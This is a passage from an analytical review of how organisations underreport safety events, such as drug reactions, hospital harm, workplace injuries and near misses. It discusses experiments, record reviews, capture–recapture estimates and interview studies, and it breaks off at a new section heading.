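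A French trial from 1994 made reporting part of a form that doctors already had to complete. Doctors in ten departments of a hospital in Nancy spent eight weeks with a discharge form that asked about drug reactions and eight weeks with the usual system, in random order. The form roughly doubled the number of reports, according to Shalviri and colleagues (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.8). This tests the recording step more directly than training does. A doctor who has to answer a question about every patient cannot forget to start a report, though the doctor can still tick "no" without thinking.

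Of these studies, a Chinese one with no control group comes closest to testing an enforced duty. From 2009, a large hospital in Zhengzhou paid its doctors a bonus of 20 yuan for each report of a drug reaction. Pharmacists also searched the medical charts for unreported reactions, and the hospital fined the doctor 50 yuan for each one they found. If a doctor expects the pharmacists to find half of all unreported reactions, reporting is worth up to 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 45 yuan of time and trouble. This is the earlier reporting condition with a bonus added. The evidence for the scheme is poor, although it looks well designed in theory. Shalviri and colleagues combined the results with those of a Spanish hospital that also paid its doctors to report. They estimated a fourfold rise in reporting after one year, with an interval from 0.3 to 57, which is too wide to be of much use.

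None of the 15 studies in the review counted false reports. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to copy the interventions, because a bonus for every report could easily encourage worthless ones.

### Self-audits and visits in Norway

Unlike most doctors who report a drug reaction, a firm that reports its own violation is admitting wrongdoing. In *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations*, Telle (2012) tested how truthfully firms report their own violations. The Norwegian environmental agency wanted to know whether 1,975 firms that imported goods such as toys, electronics and building products from Asia followed the rules on hazardous substances, which it had hardly enforced before 2007. Because the agency knew little about the firms and could audit only a fraction of them, it chose at random which firms to audit and how.

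Between 2008 and 2010, the agency carried out 420 self-audits and 114 on-site audits. Both used the same form, which was about eight pages long. In a self-audit, the firm filled it in and posted it to the agency, while in an on-site audit an official filled it in at the firm. Agency staff then judged from the completed form whether the firm had broken any rule. The forms did not show which type of audit they came from, although the team was small enough that an evaluator might occasionally have recognised a firm.

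On-site audits found at least one violation in 54% of firms and self-audits in only 30%. Since chance had decided which firms got a visit, the true rate should have been about the same in both groups. If the officials missed nothing, self-audits revealed 56% of the firms in violation (30 out of 54), and the share would be lower if the officials also missed some. (The working paper states that self-audits found violations in 80% fewer firms, but its own figures give 44%. It was the visits that found violations in 80% more firms.)

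Telle interprets the gap as evasion, but acknowledges that some firms may not have understood the rules. An official who knows the regulations can recognise a banned substance on a product sheet that a toy importer would overlook. The experiment therefore cannot separate failure to recognise a violation from failure to describe it truthfully. It largely excludes failure to send a report, because the agency had ordered the firms to return the form. A firm that must report an event without being asked can also stay silent.

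In the same experiment, the agency wrote to a randomly chosen group of firms before the audits began, telling them that it would audit more importers and might report serious violations to the police. Auditors later found violations in 41% of the firms that had received the letter and 33% of those that had not. The difference was not statistically significant, and it shrank to about two percentage points after Telle allowed for the year and type of firm. The results are still consistent with the letter having reduced violations by up to about ten points. Because both groups faced the same increased risk of an audit, the comparison measured the effect of knowing about the increase, not the effect of the increase itself.

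An actual audit had a clearer effect. Auditors found violations in 26% of firms that the agency had audited the year before, compared with 41% of the others. A previous visit reduced the rate by 28 percentage points and a previous self-audit by 12. The published version (Telle, 2013) reaches the same conclusions on all three points. But most of the follow-up audits were self-audits, so some firms may have learned to fill in the form more favourably instead of changing what they imported. Telle found nearly the same effect after allowing for the type of follow-up audit, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

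Telle attributes the letter's weak effect and the audit's strong effect to the agency's normal practice of giving first offenders only a warning. A firm that expects a second chance has little reason to obey before it is caught, and some reason not to find out what the rules require. In the reporting condition, the fine F was close to zero on first discovery, so a greater chance of discovery barely raised the expected fine. If so, the letter's weak effect is consistent with the economic theory, and it suggests that announcing more inspections will probably achieve little when the regulator forgives every first omission.

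### Changing who pays the auditor in Gujarat

Visits by officials are more reliable than self-audits but cost more. Telle suggests a compromise in which a third party, such as a consultant, approves the firm's self-audit. The Indian state of Gujarat had a system of this kind, and it worked very badly. Large polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and send the readings to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

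Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator that changed these incentives at 233 randomly chosen plants and left the usual system in place at 240 others. At the treated plants, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated the measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the repeat measurements also received higher pay.

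Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit, regardless of the actual level. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the particulate limit, while the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. At most about one violation in eight reached the regulator, even though auditors filed reports on every plant. The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The treated plants also reduced their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

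Of these experiments, this one best isolates the description step. The report was compulsory and the auditor knew which pollutants to measure, so the outcome depended little on noticing or recognising anything. Unlike the drug-reaction trials, this experiment also had an independent reading to compare with the report, because the measurements were repeated.

It is much less clear which part of the new arrangement made auditors more honest. Random assignment may have done it, because a plant could no longer pick a lenient auditor or replace a strict one. Payment from the central fund meant the plant could no longer withhold the fee. The fixed fee was also higher than plants had typically paid, and an auditor who is paid too little to take a proper measurement may well invent one. The repeat measurements made it more likely that someone would catch a false reading, and the accuracy bonus gave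 auditors a direct reason to measure accurately.

Every treated plant got the whole package, so comparing treated and untreated plants shows only its combined effect. The bonus began a year later than the rest, which gives a hint of its effect. But by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the repeat measurements were real, so any improvement in the second year could come from the bonus or from that knowledge. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the treated plants. This makes it unlikely that the old auditors were simply incompetent, but it does not separate the effect of the fee from that of the checks.

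Testing every combination of random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and bonus would require 16 groups, each with about 30 of the 473 plants. This could work if the four changes had separate effects that add up, but their effects probably depend on each other. An auditor who fears the repeat measurements but still depends on the plant for future work has competing incentives, and which is stronger may depend on the size of the penalty. A regulator that can afford only one of the four changes therefore cannot tell from this experiment which to choose.

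In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four researchers doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen plants in Gujarat and found only a slight increase in compliance. They suspected that random visits were a poor use of inspectors, who found more extreme violators when they chose the plants themselves. Random visits are good for measuring how common violations are, but inspectors with useful suspicions may catch more violations by following them.

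### From routine reports to rare events

The near-miss experiments probably apply best to serious events in large organisations. They test a judgement that engineers make in practice, their participants included NASA staff, and the airline data are consistent with their results. Their main limitation is that participants had nothing to lose, whereas an engineer who recognises a near miss on a real project may fear having to explain it to a manager.

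Increases elsewhere are unlikely to come close to the tenfold increase among Portuguese doctors. An organisation that already reports 59% of its events, as in the earlier example, could increase its reports by at most 70%. A doctor can also file a drug report alone, and the drug usually gets the blame. In a chemical company, a report about a runaway reaction may pass through a plant manager and a lawyer before it reaches the regulator, and training the operators does not change what the manager and the lawyer have to lose.

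The Norwegian and Indian experiments come closer, because they studied organisations that had something to hide. But the audited Norwegian firms had only about 120 employees on average, and the violations in both countries were continuing. An inspector can find a banned substance in a warehouse months after it arrived, and an engineer can measure a chimney a second time. An auditor cannot measure a ten-second loss of backup power again and has to rely on the traces it left at the time. Outside auditors may therefore help much less with brief events than with steady pollution.

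Rare events are also hard to study experimentally. Suppose a regulator randomly gives 200 of 400 plants protection for staff who report events, and each plant has a reportable event once in ten years on average. After two years there would be about 40 events in each group. If the protection raised reporting from 50% to 70%, the regulator would receive 28 reports from one group and 20 from the other, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers would also have to know about the events that nobody reported. They could avoid both problems by planting harmless test faults, with the consent of senior management, and counting how many appear in internal records. This would measure quite well whether staff notice, recognise and record faults. It would reveal little about whether the company would report a real and embarrassing failure to its regulator, because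 the managers who make that decision would know that the fault was a test.

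## Measuring what is missing by comparison with independent records

An unreported event often leaves a trace in other records. A patient's chart may describe an infection that never appeared in the hospital's incident system, and an insurer may have paid a claim for a broken wrist that the employer never entered in its injury log. In a record review, researchers search documents kept for other purposes, list the events they find, and check whether each one was reported. In capture–recapture, they compare two incomplete lists of events and use the overlap to estimate how many events are on neither.

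Record review is the simpler method, and because reviewers know exactly which events lack a report, they can ask the organisation why. But they can only find events that someone wrote down. If a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug without causing harm and does not record it, reviewers will not discover the mistake. Such events are almost certainly missing from the reports too, so record review tends to make reporting look more complete than it is.

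### Patient harm in American hospitals

The most informative record reviews come from the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). For the more recent one, HHS OIG reviewed the medical records of a random sample of 770 patients who left acute-care hospitals in October 2018. All had Medicare, the federal insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over. Reviewers found 299 harm events at 179 hospitals. HHS OIG estimated that a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients nationally suffered harm, and that better care could have prevented 43% of it.

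HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) describes how reviewers looked for harm in an earlier sample, from October 2008. Nurses searched the records for signs of harm, and medical coders searched the billing data for conditions that patients did not have on admission. Readmission within 30 days also marked a case for review. Physicians then read the 420 marked cases and identified 302 harm events.

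BenefitsPRO (2025) quotes the newer study's broad definition of harm, which covers any undesirable clinical outcome that results from care rather than from the underlying disease, however mild and whether or not anyone could have prevented it. A rash from a correctly prescribed antibiotic would count. Most of the 299 events were not preventable, and the law did not require hospitals to report most of them to any authority. A hospital that failed to record one of them had missed some harm but had not necessarily broken a rule.

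In 2023, HHS OIG asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting or other surveillance systems had captured each event. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals replied about 266 of the 299 events. They had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and their answers for the other 16% were unclear to HHS OIG. The hospitals therefore missed between 49% and 65% of the 266 events.

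Hospital staff explained most of the omissions as a matter of definition. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, they did not consider the outcome to be harm in 46% of the missed events, often because it was a known complication or side effect. In another 20%, they could not distinguish the harm from the patient's disease, and in 16%, recording that type of event was not standard practice (Fierce Healthcare gives 18%). Some hospitals only required reports of harm that led to serious injury or death, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Staff said that their systems should have captured 8% of the missed events, and that 4% were discovered only after the patient had gone home.

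These answers suggest that recognition was a much bigger problem than neglect. They are weaker evidence about concealment, because the respondents were explaining their own hospital's omissions to a federal inspector five years after the event, and few people would tell an inspector that a colleague had kept quiet out of fear.

Hospitals were no more likely to capture events that caused severe harm than those that caused temporary harm. Teaching hospitals missed 62% of events and other hospitals 46%, possibly because teaching hospitals provide more complex care. Of the 48 captured events for which HHS OIG had enough information, hospitals investigated 17, and 11 of these investigations led to an improvement such as staff training.

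### Did hospitals get better between 2008 and 2018?

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* updates an earlier study that also compared reviewed charts with hospitals' systems. In that study's 2008 sample, hospitals gave information about 293 events and had captured only 40 of them, or 14%. The share missed fell from 86% to 49% over ten years, but the earlier study had no large group of unclear events, so it is fairer to compare the shares that hospitals said they had captured, which rose from 14% to 35%.

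Even this may overstate the improvement. The 2012 study covered incident reporting systems, while the 2025 study also counted other forms of surveillance. A hospital that discovered a harm event by searching its own charts would count as having captured it in 2025, but not necessarily in 2012. This could make a large difference, because in the 2025 study a review of medical records had flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time patient monitoring had flagged 40%. Nurses and doctors may therefore not have become much more likely to file a report. On the other hand, the earlier survey came about two years after the events and the later one about five, so hospitals in the later survey had more time to lose records or forget what they had done, which would make the improvement look smaller.

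The reasons in the 2012 study are similar, although they came from hospital administrators guessing at what their staff had thought. The administrators judged that staff had probably not perceived 62% of all events as reportable. They gave the lack of any obvious error as the reason for 12%, an expected outcome for another 12%, and the event being common for 8%. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only one of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. Falls are sudden and hospitals train staff to report them, while catheter infections develop over days and happen often. This looks like a mild form of the normalisation that Vaughan described at NASA, although many of these infections involved no departure from any standard.

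The remaining 25% of events were of types that staff usually did report. Administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or had assumed a colleague would file the report. Even if reminders had led staff to report all of these events, the hospitals would have captured only 38% of events overall. All 189 hospitals surveyed had incident reporting systems, but staff had used these systems to report only two of the 18 most serious events, those that caused death or permanent disability.

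### From the hospital's records to the authorities

HHS OIG then checked whether hospitals had to report the 94 captured events from the 2018 sample to outside bodies, and whether they had done so. A physician compared each event with the reporting rules of the state where it happened. The physician and a nurse who specialised in infections also checked whether CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, required hospitals to report it to the national infection database. Hospitals were required to report 15 of the 94 events and had reported five of those 15.

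Hospitals reported infections more reliably than other harm. They reported four of the nine events that CMS required them to report, but only one of the eight that states required (two events fell under both sets of rules). The events that were never reported to states included two deaths and two cases of permanent harm. One patient died after waiting five days for surgery to remove dying intestinal tissue, and the hospital's staff could not confirm whether they had reported the event.

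Misjudgement explains at least some of the missing infection reports. Staff at one hospital did not report a *C. difficile* infection, a serious bowel infection that often spreads in hospitals, because they believed the patient had it before admission, but the reviewers found that it had developed more than three days after admission. For other infections, staff either wrongly thought the case did not meet the criteria or could not find out whether anyone had reported it. HHS OIG counted "don't know" as not reported, so the real number of reports may be slightly above five.

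Five out of 15 is 33%, but with such a small sample the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 62%. The true uncertainty is probably wider, because the usual calculation treats the events as independent, and the 94 captured events came from only 61 patients. The reviewers may also have misclassified some cases. If two of the unreported events were not reportable, the rate would be five out of 13, or 38%. The result therefore makes near-complete reporting unlikely, but it is consistent with a rate of either one in six or one in two.

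This 33% also excludes events that hospitals never captured. If the rules covered the same proportion of uncaptured events, and hospitals reported none of those, the formula for the reporting chain puts the share of reportable events that hospitals reported at 0.35 × 0.33, or about 12%. The figure would be about 17% if hospitals had captured all the unclear events and reported them at the same rate. HHS OIG did not publish these estimates, which depend on a small sample and an assumption about the uncaptured events.

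Reporting to states also showed little sign of improvement. In the 2008 sample, state rules covered 35 of the 293 events, and hospitals had reported three events. In the 2018 sample, state rules covered eight of the 94 captured events. If the same proportion held for all 266 events, about 23 were reportable. Hospitals had reported one. The numbers are too small to show a decline, but they do not support the idea that better internal records led to more external reports.

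HHS OIG recommended that federal agencies agree on common definitions of harm, and that CMS ensure surveyors prioritize holding hospitals accountable for harm. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed with the second recommendation, and had not carried it out when HHS OIG closed it in November 2025.

Clearer definitions would not be enough in every case. Two of the studies listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* examined falls that seriously injured Medicare patients and put them in hospital. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of these falls, and home health agencies failed to report more than half. Such falls are hard to mistake for a normal part of care, and the hospital stay leaves a record that the organisation that should have reported the fall does not control.

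### Estimating what neither list contains

Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch carries the mark. The same reasoning works for lists of accidents. Suppose an insurer knows of 60 injuries at a factory, the regulator knows of 50, and 30 of these are on both lists. The regulator therefore knows of half the insurer's injuries. If it also knows of half of all injuries at the factory, then its 50 injuries are half of the total, and the total is 100. In general, if the lists contain n₁ and n₂ events and have m in common, the estimated total is

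N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

With 60 injuries on one list, 50 on the other and 30 on both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different injuries, so an estimated 20 are on neither.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that the regulator is just as likely to know of an injury whether or not the insurer knows of it. But both lists tend to include the injuries that are hardest to overlook. Suppose a factory has 100 serious and 100 minor injuries. The insurer learns of 90 serious and 30 minor ones, and the regulator learns of 90 serious and 10 minor ones. If the lists are independent within each group, they share 81 serious and three minor injuries. The formula then gives 120 × 100 / 84, or about 143 injuries in total. The lists contain 136 different injuries, so the formula implies that only about seven are missing from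 both, when the true number is 64.

The estimate is too low because the serious injuries make the overlap large, which makes both lists look nearly complete. In this example, applying the formula separately to serious and minor injuries gives the correct total of 100 for each. Researchers make similar adjustments for characteristics such as age, industry and type of injury, but they cannot adjust for anything the lists do not record, such as whether a supervisor discouraged the worker from reporting.

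Boden and Ozonoff (2008), in *Capture–Recapture Estimates of Nonfatal Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, expected this kind of dependence in their own data. The same employee may be responsible for both of a company's reports, and an injury that a worker never mentions to a supervisor will very rarely reach either list. They measured dependence with an odds ratio. If a events are on both lists, b and c are on only one, and d are on neither, the odds ratio is

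OR = (a × d) / (b × c), so that d = OR × (b × c) / a.

In the first example, a is 30, b is 30 and c is 20. If the lists are independent, the odds ratio is 1 and d, the number of unseen injuries, is 20, as before. An odds ratio of 3 would make d 60, and an odds ratio of 5 would make it 100, raising the total from 100 injuries to 180. Researchers cannot work out the right ratio from the two lists alone, because it depends on d, which is unknown. A third list can help, or they can try several ratios and see how much the estimate changes.

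Poor matching has the opposite effect. If the researchers fail to match five of the 30 shared injuries because someone misspelt a name or entered the wrong date, the overlap falls to 25 and the estimated total rises to 120. The estimated number on neither list rises from 20 to 35.

### Workplace injuries

Boden and Ozonoff applied the method to workplace injuries in six American states between 1998 and 2001. One list came from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees for injuries at work. The other came from the annual injury survey of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), in which a sample of employers must copy details from the injury logs that federal safety rules require. The two systems cover different types of injury, so they kept only injuries that caused an absence long enough to qualify for compensation in the state, which usually meant more than three days. They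 linked most records automatically by details such as name, employer and date of injury. Two people then checked further possible matches found by software.

In Minnesota, the compensation system had 112,251 injuries and the survey had 117,154, and 75,916 injuries were on both lists. The formula gives a total of about 173,000, with nearly 20,000 on neither list. Across the six states, assuming the two sources are independent, the compensation systems missed more than 180,000 injuries and the survey missed almost 340,000, including about 69,000 missing from both. With an odds ratio of 5, the compensation systems missed more than 450,000 and the survey more than 610,000.

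The following percentages are Boden and Ozonoff's estimates of completeness, adjusted for characteristics of the worker, injury and employer. The first three columns of figures assume that the lists are independent.

| State | Compensation | BLS survey | Either list | Either list if the odds ratio is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | 93% | 55% | 96% | 86% |
| West Virginia | 91% | 76% | 97% | 90% |
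| Oregon | 77% | 56% | 88% | 68% |
| Wisconsin | 75% | 65% | 92% | 74% |
| New Mexico | 67% | 51% | 84% | 57% |
| Minnesota | 65% | 68% | 87% | 67% |

In five of the six states, the compensation system was more complete than the survey. This may be because a worker who doesn't file a compensation claim loses money, but loses nothing if the employer leaves the injury out of its log, and so has no reason to check the log. Entering injuries in the log is also a minor task for whoever does it, and that person may never have studied the rules. In Washington and West Virginia, where compensation records were most complete, a single public insurer handled all claims. Elsewhere, many private insurers had to send their data to the state, and cases could get lost in that extra step.

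The size of the gap in the BLS survey remains in dispute. Estimates of the undercount have ranged from 20% to 70% of cases, according to *Examining evidence on whether BLS undercounts workplace injuries and illnesses* (2008), and other analysts have questioned whether it is significant. Nestoriak and Pierce (2009), in *Comparing Workers’ Compensation claims with establishments’ responses to the SOII*, re-examined Boden and Ozonoff's comparison. One difficulty is that compensation records usually identify the firm, while the survey samples individual workplaces. If a restaurant chain has 20 branches and only five are in the survey, an injury at one of the other 15 will be missing from the survey even though nobody failed to report it. Boden and Ozonoff corrected for this by assuming that all branches of a firm had the same injury and reporting rates, which may not be true.

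Other countries have similar gaps. A 1998 Dutch capture–recapture study, cited by Boden and Ozonoff, concluded that employers had reported only 36% of workplace injuries to the government. More recently, *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden* compared 70,063 injuries in an official register with 44,075 in an insurer's records, and found 31,189 in both. The simple formula would put about 16,000 injuries on neither list, but the study estimated 13,522 after adjusting for sex, age and country of birth. Under-reporting was 22.6% among workers in precarious jobs and 15% among those in standard jobs. Injuries to workers with little job security seem more likely to be missing from both lists. If so, a single national figure would be a poor guide to under-reporting at a firm that relies on temporary staff.

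Even work-related deaths can be missing from the responsible authority's register. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* combined four Norwegian registers from the early 2000s and found 246 fatal work injuries, 44% more than the labour inspectorate had registered. The inspectorate's register therefore lacked about three in ten of the deaths. These deaths could hardly have gone unnoticed, so the failures must have come later, for example when someone had to recognise a death as work-related or pass on the information. The study also compared the four registers with estimates from only two of them, and concluded that such two-list estimates may be more realistic than routine statistics.

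### Ships, railways and medical devices

A ship's accidents should appear in the records of its flag state, the country that registers it. *Underreporting of maritime accidents to vessel accident databases* (Hassel, Asbjørnslett and Hole, 2011) compared the records of several flag states with a commercial database for the years 2005 to 2009. The paper estimated that the flag states' records contained no more than 14% of accidents in the worst case and 74% in the best. The commercial database contained between 4% and 62%, depending on the flag. On average, about half of all accidents seemed to be missing.

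The figures for the flag states are upper limits because an event on one list is more likely to be on the other. A collision that closes a harbour will probably reach both the authority and the database, while a small engine-room fire at sea may reach neither. The wide variation between flags is probably more useful to a regulator than the average. International shipping rules are broadly similar, so the variation suggests that much depends on how each country applies them.

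In a 2011 review of injury reports from Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks, and its contractors, the Rail Safety and Standards Board estimated that 500 to 600 injuries that kept workers off the job had gone unreported over about five years. It linked the omissions partly to pressure to keep accident figures low. Such an estimate is less certain than a list of named cases. Researchers who have no independent records for comparison can look at the ratio of minor to serious injuries. Serious injuries such as broken legs are hard to hide, so a contractor that reports many of them but very few minor ones has probably left out some of the minor ones, though an unusual ratio could also reflect unusual work.

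Medical-device manufacturers in the United States must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions within 30 days of learning of them. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022, comparing the date each manufacturer said it learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report. According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, 71% of reports were on time, 4.5% were up to five months late, and 9.1% arrived more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event.

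BMJ Group also says that over 1.2 million reports missed the deadline. This total must include the 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports were demonstrably late, or 16% of those with usable dates. These late reports made up 7% of all death reports (1,004 reports), 13% of injury reports and 14% of malfunction reports.

Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports. An average across all 3,028 manufacturers therefore describes hardly any of them well, and a regulator could achieve a lot by inspecting those three. Late reports were also more common for high-risk devices (22.4%) than for low-risk ones (6.9%), although a few products with very many reports may explain the high-risk group's rate.

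Unlike the others, this study starts from reports that did arrive, so it measures late reporting and excludes events that manufacturers never reported. The manufacturer also supplies the date from which the 30 days run, and can make a late report look punctual by entering a later date. The true share of late reports may be higher than 16%, but no one can tell how much higher without access to the companies' complaint files.

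### What a rate of missing reports leaves out

Averaging these percentages across industries would be a mistake because the studies start from different sets of cases. The hospital studies use any harm that a physician can find in a chart, Boden and Ozonoff use injuries serious enough to qualify for compensation, and Everhart and colleagues use reports that the FDA already has. A hospital that appears to miss half of its events may therefore be as honest as a manufacturer that files 71% of its reports on time.

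The rates also provide little evidence about motives. Everhart and colleagues could not determine why manufacturers were late, and Boden and Ozonoff did not know the main reasons for the gaps in their lists. Researchers in the hospital studies could ask about reasons, but they could ask only the organisations that had failed to report.

Neither method can count most near misses, because a near miss injures nobody and so produces no insurance claim, no hospital stay and often no note. Automatic flight recording makes aviation a partial exception. In most other industries, researchers can only count the near misses that someone chose to mention, and the share of near misses that goes unreported may be much higher than any figure in this section.

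Without an independent record, people often judge reporting by the number of reports alone, which can be badly misleading. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared drug errors in eight hospital units. She had expected well-led units to have fewer errors, but they had higher rates of detected errors. She attributed this to nurses in these units feeling able to discuss mistakes openly, which brought more mistakes to light. Eight units are too few to rule out other explanations, such as sicker patients in the better-run units. Still, the finding fits Reason's case for just culture.

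Suppose one hospital has 100 harm events and reports 60 of them, while another has 80 and reports 20. The first hospital has 25% more events, but it reports 60% of them while the second reports only 25%, so it would look three times as dangerous to someone who counted only reports. A regulator that rewards low report counts would therefore reward the second hospital mainly for underreporting.

Macrae (2015) argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that healthcare should largely stop counting reports. In his view, hospitals copied aviation's forms and databases without the investigations that make them useful. Patient falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to the English health service's national system, and another report of a common type of fall teaches investigators very little. A decline in reports may mean that care has become safer, or that staff have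 grown tired of reporting or stopped noticing the problem. Using the numbers to judge performance also tempts organisations to manipulate them. Macrae notes that airline investigators, unlike many hospital managers, worry about receiving too many reports, because they could miss important signals among trivial ones.

This is a strong argument against setting targets for the total number of reports, but a much weaker one against mandatory reports of serious events. When a patient dies after a five-day delay in surgery, the state authority needs to know about that death to investigate it, even if the report adds nothing to a statistical trend. Macrae himself wants reporting systems to concentrate on serious, specific or surprising events, and supports independent national investigation of the worst ones. Investigators cannot choose which serious events to investigate if most are never reported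 to them.

The share of serious events that have a report is also a better measure than the number of reports, because it does not rise when an organisation has more accidents or files more trivial forms. But organisations could manipulate it too. If inspectors judged hospitals only by whether the events in their charts had matching reports, a hospital could improve its score by writing less in the charts.

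## Surveys and case studies: why reports are not filed

Regulators can count missing reports by comparing records, but to learn why they are missing, someone usually has to ask the people who did not file them. Their answers are harder to trust than a count, because an engineer who kept quiet out of fear may tell a researcher that the event was trivial. Researchers have tried to address this problem by collecting confidential diaries or by checking managers' accounts against their actions.

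### Operators who corrected their own mistakes

In *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004) reread 50 reports from a Dutch chemical plant about failures that staff had put right, and found that hardly anyone had reported a mistake of their own. Near-miss reporting at the plant had seemed to work very well. About 200 employees and the contract workers filed two reports a day on average, and the system had run for about seven years with a guarantee against punishment.

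Earlier research had suggested that people might fail to report incidents because they fear discipline or embarrassment, expect management to do nothing, regard incidents as part of the job, or find the form too much trouble. Van der Schaaf and Kanse discussed these explanations with managers, safety staff and operators at the plant, most of whom thought that fear or shame might be stopping operators from reporting. The researchers then settled on six categories of reasons: the operator was afraid or ashamed, there was nothing to learn from the event, the event was not suitable for the system, the operator had fully corrected the mistake, the mistake had left no consequences, or something else.

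To find out which of these mattered, the researchers asked one of the plant's five shifts to keep diaries for 15 working days. Twenty-one of the 24 operators took part, filling in a short confidential form whenever they realised they had corrected a mistake of their own. The form asked what had happened, what could have happened, and whether and why the operator would have reported it to the normal system. The Dutch operators gave reasons in their own words, so they could mention things the researchers had not thought of, whereas Sharon Clarke's earlier survey of British train drivers had offered six ready-made reasons for not reporting.

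The operators recorded 33 corrected mistakes and would have reported only three of them. They did not say why they would leave five of the other 30 unreported. Two people working separately identified 32 reasons in the remaining 25 cases. They agreed on the category for 28 of the reasons, then settled the rest. None of the reasons concerned fear or shame. The operators wrote, for example, that everyone already knew about the confusing situation, that the system was not meant for such events, or that they had made and fixed the mistake themselves, while one had been too busy.

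On average, the operators judged the potential consequences of their mistakes to be as serious as those of the incidents that people normally reported, but the actual outcomes were milder. At most five of the 33 mistakes left any trace, such as a minor delay, while 20 of the 50 events from the reporting system had led to minor repair costs, and in 14 the hazard had persisted for a significant time. The operators seem to have judged the events by their outcomes, much like the participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, who rated a lucky manager about as highly as a successful one.

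The diaries also give a rough idea of how much the reporting system missed. The shift recorded 2.2 corrected mistakes per working day. If the plant ran three similar shifts a day, its operators corrected six or seven of their own mistakes a day, while the system received two reports a day about events of every kind.

This was a small study of a plant with an unusually strong reporting culture. Even if the 32 reasons were a random sample, fear could still account for up to about 9% of all such reasons. Operators who were too ashamed to report a mistake might also have left it out of their diaries. But if the diaries are roughly right, most of these events went unreported even though the guarantee against punishment had largely removed the fear of reporting. Just culture can make it safe to report a mistake, but people may still not think the mistake is worth reporting.

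### Pilots who write two lines

Shame is much more prominent in research on airline pilots. For *Why Commercial Pilots Voluntarily Report Self-Inflicted Incidents*, Sieberichs and Kluge brought together seven safety experts from a European airline in summer 2019 to discuss why pilots do or do not voluntarily report incidents they caused themselves. The discussion lasted almost two and a half hours.

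The experts thought that pilots were particularly reluctant to admit to poor manual flying, because it is the most basic skill of the profession. Pilots were also less likely to report breaking a rule than making an unintentional error. Promotion could increase their reluctance, since a chief instructor is not supposed to make mistakes. Pilots who feared disciplinary action or distrusted the airline's just culture tended to use the confidential reporting option. As a result, the experts noted, some confidential reports describe conduct for which a superior ought to discipline the pilot.

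Sieberichs and Kluge also drew on earlier research linking voluntary reporting to safety climate. In the experts' experience, trust in the safety department depended on personal contact, transparent handling of reports, and feedback, and a pilot who heard nothing after the first report would not write a second.

This emphasis on shame is hard to reconcile with the Dutch diaries. Pilots may identify more closely with their skills than plant operators do. However, the experts were partly explaining other people's behaviour, and at the Dutch plant, too, people had expected fear or shame that the operators themselves did not mention. Outsiders may overestimate fear, or those who feel it may not admit it. Sieberichs and Kluge even cite van der Schaaf and Kanse to support the view that shame affects reporting in the chemical industry, although no operator mentioned it in the diaries.

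The findings on how pilots judge and word their reports are more specific and therefore more useful. One pilot thought the aircraft had banked no more than 25 degrees, but the flight data showed 50. Two pilots in the same cockpit could disagree about whether flying for two minutes with the wrong air-pressure setting was worth reporting. An incident could also seem less serious two nights later, when the pilot was at home with family.

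For less serious incidents, pilots often wrote only two lines, which the experts called an "alibi report". They did this so that just culture would protect them if the airline discovered the incident in its flight data. Such a report counts as filed and may be true, but an investigator learns very little from it. A regulator who threatened to compare reports with flight data might therefore receive many more reports without learning much more about why the incidents happened.

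Confidentiality may encourage pilots to write more. *Why Learning Opportunities From Aviation Incidents Are Lacking*, a companion study, examined 2,208 voluntary reports that pilots at a European airline had filed between 2002 and 2019. The researchers excluded 464 reports, mostly because they were incomplete or in the wrong category, and classified the rest by type of error and by underlying conditions such as fatigue or distraction. Confidential reports contained more information about these conditions. But pilots chose whether to report confidentially, and the experts in the focus group thought that those with a greater need to explain themselves tended to do so. The difference may therefore reflect which pilots chose confidentiality rather than any effect of confidentiality itself.

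The study also found that pilots reported some types of error more often than others, and that there were especially few opportunities to learn from poor decisions. It had no independent count of poor decisions, so it cannot show to what extent this was because pilots concealed them, failed to recognise them, or seldom made them.

Both studies concern voluntary reports, whereas pilots have less discretion when the law requires a report. The focus group was also limited because all seven experts worked for the same airline, the moderators knew them personally, and the discussion left out some forms of fear, such as fear of an unfair performance review.

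### Managers who assess before they report

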